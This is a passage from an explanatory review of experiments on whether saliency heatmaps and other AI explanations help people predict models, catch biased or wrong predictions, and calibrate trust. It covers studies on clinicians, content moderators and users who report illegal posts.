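In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues kept the highlights' appearance constant and varied only their accuracy. They drew random wavy lines and added a peak to some and a valley to others. A simulated AI system labeled each line A or B according to the added feature. The lines had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the highlight to find the added one.

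For some of the 200 participants, the highlight covered the whole feature. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Participants practiced by guessing the system's answers for 20 lines, and learned its answer after each guess. They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines, with highlights but without feedback, and described the rule they thought the system followed.

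| Feature covered | Correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but the other two groups did clearly worse than the first group. Nobody in those two groups predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly, so a highlight that covered most of the true cause was almost useless to them.

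Most people learned little even from a perfect highlight. It marked the right place, but they still had to notice whether the line rose or fell there. Some people predicted the answers well but described the wrong rule. People's ratings of the explanations matched their success only when the highlights were fully correct.

Baer and colleagues chose meaningless lines so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A user who sees red squares just beside a six-fingered hand would probably still look at the hand. This would help the user find the flaw, but it could also lead them to credit the judge with a reason it never used.

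### Equal trust in different heatmaps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured trust and understanding in the same people. They divided 166 graduates in information and communication technology into three groups. One saw maps from Grad-CAM, one from guided backpropagation, and one from LIME, which alters parts of a picture and marks the sections that affect the answer most.

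For each of 12 kinds of objects, the participants saw three pictures with heatmaps and estimated how often an image classifier would recognize such objects. They also guessed which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. The table compares their errors with some of the usual mathematical measures.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points | Lower |
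| Wrong guesses about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% | Lower |
| Deletion | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 | Lower |
| Insertion | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 | Higher |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Higher |

People who saw Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups did, although the differences were small. Guided backpropagation was best on four of seven mathematical measures. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations or their trust in the classifier and the maps, even though guided backpropagation had produced nearly the same maps for trained and random networks in Adebayo and colleagues' weight check.

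Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they couldn't tell whether the maps helped anyone. They also checked whether people made better estimates for the kinds of objects whose maps had better mathematical scores. The results were contradictory. With LIME, for example, better deletion scores went with better estimates, but better insertion scores went with worse ones. Everyone judged the same 12 kinds of objects, too few to establish such a relationship.

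Some researchers still evaluate heatmaps by asking people to rate them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure plausibility, but they cannot show whether the students understood the model or whether it deserved their trust.

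Explanations often increase trust, but more trust leads to better decisions only when the model is right. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

Accuracy is easier to interpret than trust, because researchers can compare a doctor's diagnosis with the correct one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heatmap was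 not statistically significant.

In a larger experiment, 220 physicians in the United States read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant, which was right about six cases and wrong about two. As an explanation for the advice, some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

| Advice | Physicians correct with boxes | Physicians correct with a typical example |
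|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference between the explanations was inconclusive, and most physicians made the wrong diagnosis with either explanation. Physicians with boxes agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the boxes caused.

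The assistant was simulated and radiologists had prepared its boxes, so the boxes could not be faithful to any model's reasoning. They still improved diagnoses by directing attention to the right place.

Other kinds of explanation can be equally persuasive. *Proto-Caps* reports an experiment in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a model that rated features of each nodule and showed matching examples. These explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, and tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong. Six people are too few to establish the size of either effect.

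### A visible shortcut that clinicians ignored

If heatmaps let people catch a model's errors, the errors should be easiest to catch when the heatmap highlights something obviously irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from one of these models that highlights the bones instead of the lungs, because bone density reveals age.

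The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw heatmaps with the models' predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. Each clinician received predictions for six patients. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), three of these predictions were systematically biased.

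Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and this difference was not significant. The biased predictions caused harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had considered the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice the problem.

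The heatmaps highlighted implausible reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, and they correctly pointed to the shortcut. But to use them, a clinician had to know what a heatmap represents, notice that this one was on the bones, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Some clinicians may have missed a step, and others may have assumed that the model could detect something in the bones that people could not see. A moderator might accept a mark on an empty patch of sky for the same reason, especially if the judge is supposed to detect traces of image generation that are invisible to people.

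The experiment was an online survey, so clinicians may behave differently with real patients. Most of the clinicians were also not specialists in reading X-rays. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used one type of explanation to check individual lesions in cancer scans. It helped them catch local errors but did not let them evaluate the logic the system used to classify the cancer.

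### The argument against training for plausibility

*The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that developers of explainable AI (XAI) should not train explanations to look plausible. People normally expect good decisions to come with sensible explanations and bad decisions with strange ones, so a strange explanation is a useful warning. The warning disappears if training makes every explanation resemble a human one, whether the model is right or wrong.

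Jin and colleagues expect users who notice that wrong answers come with convincing explanations to stop trusting the model even when it is right, and users who don't notice to accept its errors. Either way, the explanation can't help them correct the model, so a person and a model together will do no better than the model alone.

In an invented example, a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 800 are right. Before training for plausibility, 10% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones come with a strange mark. After training, only 5% of each do, so a strange mark no longer helps identify wrong verdicts.

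| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible marks | 780 | 950 |
| Right verdicts with a strange mark | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong verdicts with a strange mark | 140 | 10 |
| Correct decisions if a moderator overturns every verdict with a strange mark | 860 | 770 |

Users in a survey would rate the marks higher after the training than before it. But before the training, a moderator could use the marks to raise the number of correct decisions from 800 to 860. After it, using the marks in the same way would result in fewer correct decisions than ignoring them.

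Jin and colleagues propose rewarding explanations for being more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's contrived system, which highlights punctuation when it is wrong, would meet this goal, so Jin and colleagues also require explanations to be faithful.

Their paper is a position paper without experiments, and the clinicians' behavior raises a problem for it, because preserving the warning does little good if people ignore it. A faithful mark may also look sensible when the judge is wrong, in which case there is no warning for training to remove. For example, if the judge looks at a normal hand and miscounts the fingers, the mark belongs on the hand.

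The argument also matters less when people can check the flaw themselves. Evaluators such as VIEScore2 are trained for plausibility, since they learn to put marks where people put them, but a user can still count the fingers on a marked hand. Jin and colleagues would treat success at finding flaws as a measure of the model's performance, not of its explanations. The danger is greater with a detector of generated photographs, because a customer whose real photograph is rejected may see nothing at the marked place that they can check.

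### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Heatmaps have sometimes revealed a shortcut that nobody planted. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to show that a classifier recognized some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse". Liznerski and colleagues' detector later picked up a watermark on horse photos in the same way.

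A heatmap could easily reveal that the classifier was relying on the copyright tag, because the tag was away from the horse and was obviously not a good reason for the classification. While the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients, the researchers were looking for faults in the classifier, and they also edited the pictures to confirm what the heatmaps suggested.

Critics of heatmaps consider these successes rare. One critic knew of only one case in which researchers had learned something truly new and useful about a model from such methods. In that case, highlighted words helped people find texts that fooled a language classifier, but the work took a lot of human effort. The horse photographs seem to be a second example, but two would still be very few in a literature of many hundreds of papers.

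The critics' more basic objection is that a heatmap describes a model's response to an existing picture, so it is a poor guide to very different pictures. Developers might learn just as much by looking for what a model's errors on test pictures have in common.

The experiment by Colin and colleagues is a small test of this alternative, because its baseline group saw the pictures and the classifier's answers without maps. Grad-CAM gave people a large advantage over this group for the huskies and wolves, but none for the foxes. However, the baseline group studied only 15 pictures, and a developer could examine thousands.

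Another test used networks with a planted weakness, a small pattern that changed the network's answer whenever it appeared in a picture. Researchers compared maps from 16 attribution methods with the pattern's true location. Most methods beat an edge drawing most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map. However, a map that marks the pattern along with several other places could still lead a person to the pattern, even though it can be further from the correct map than a blank one is.

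### People who report online content

Kuturin and colleagues did not test their maps on moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on ordinary users who report illegal posts, using written explanations instead of marked regions.

The 450 participants browsed a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. They had to choose the legal provision that a post violated and explain their choice. One group worked without AI help. Another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, much like a rejection notice with one verdict and one mark. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. In the two groups with AI help, the advice was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

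When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw one suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, particularly when the wrong advice was a near miss or too broad. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct. But it did not improve people's written reasons, and sometimes made them worse than those written without help.

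A service that rejects pictures could try the same approach by showing a moderator which regions lowered the score and which raised it. The experiment doesn't establish that this would work for pictures, because a reader can assess the reason given in a legal argument, while a second highlighted region would only give the moderator another place to look.
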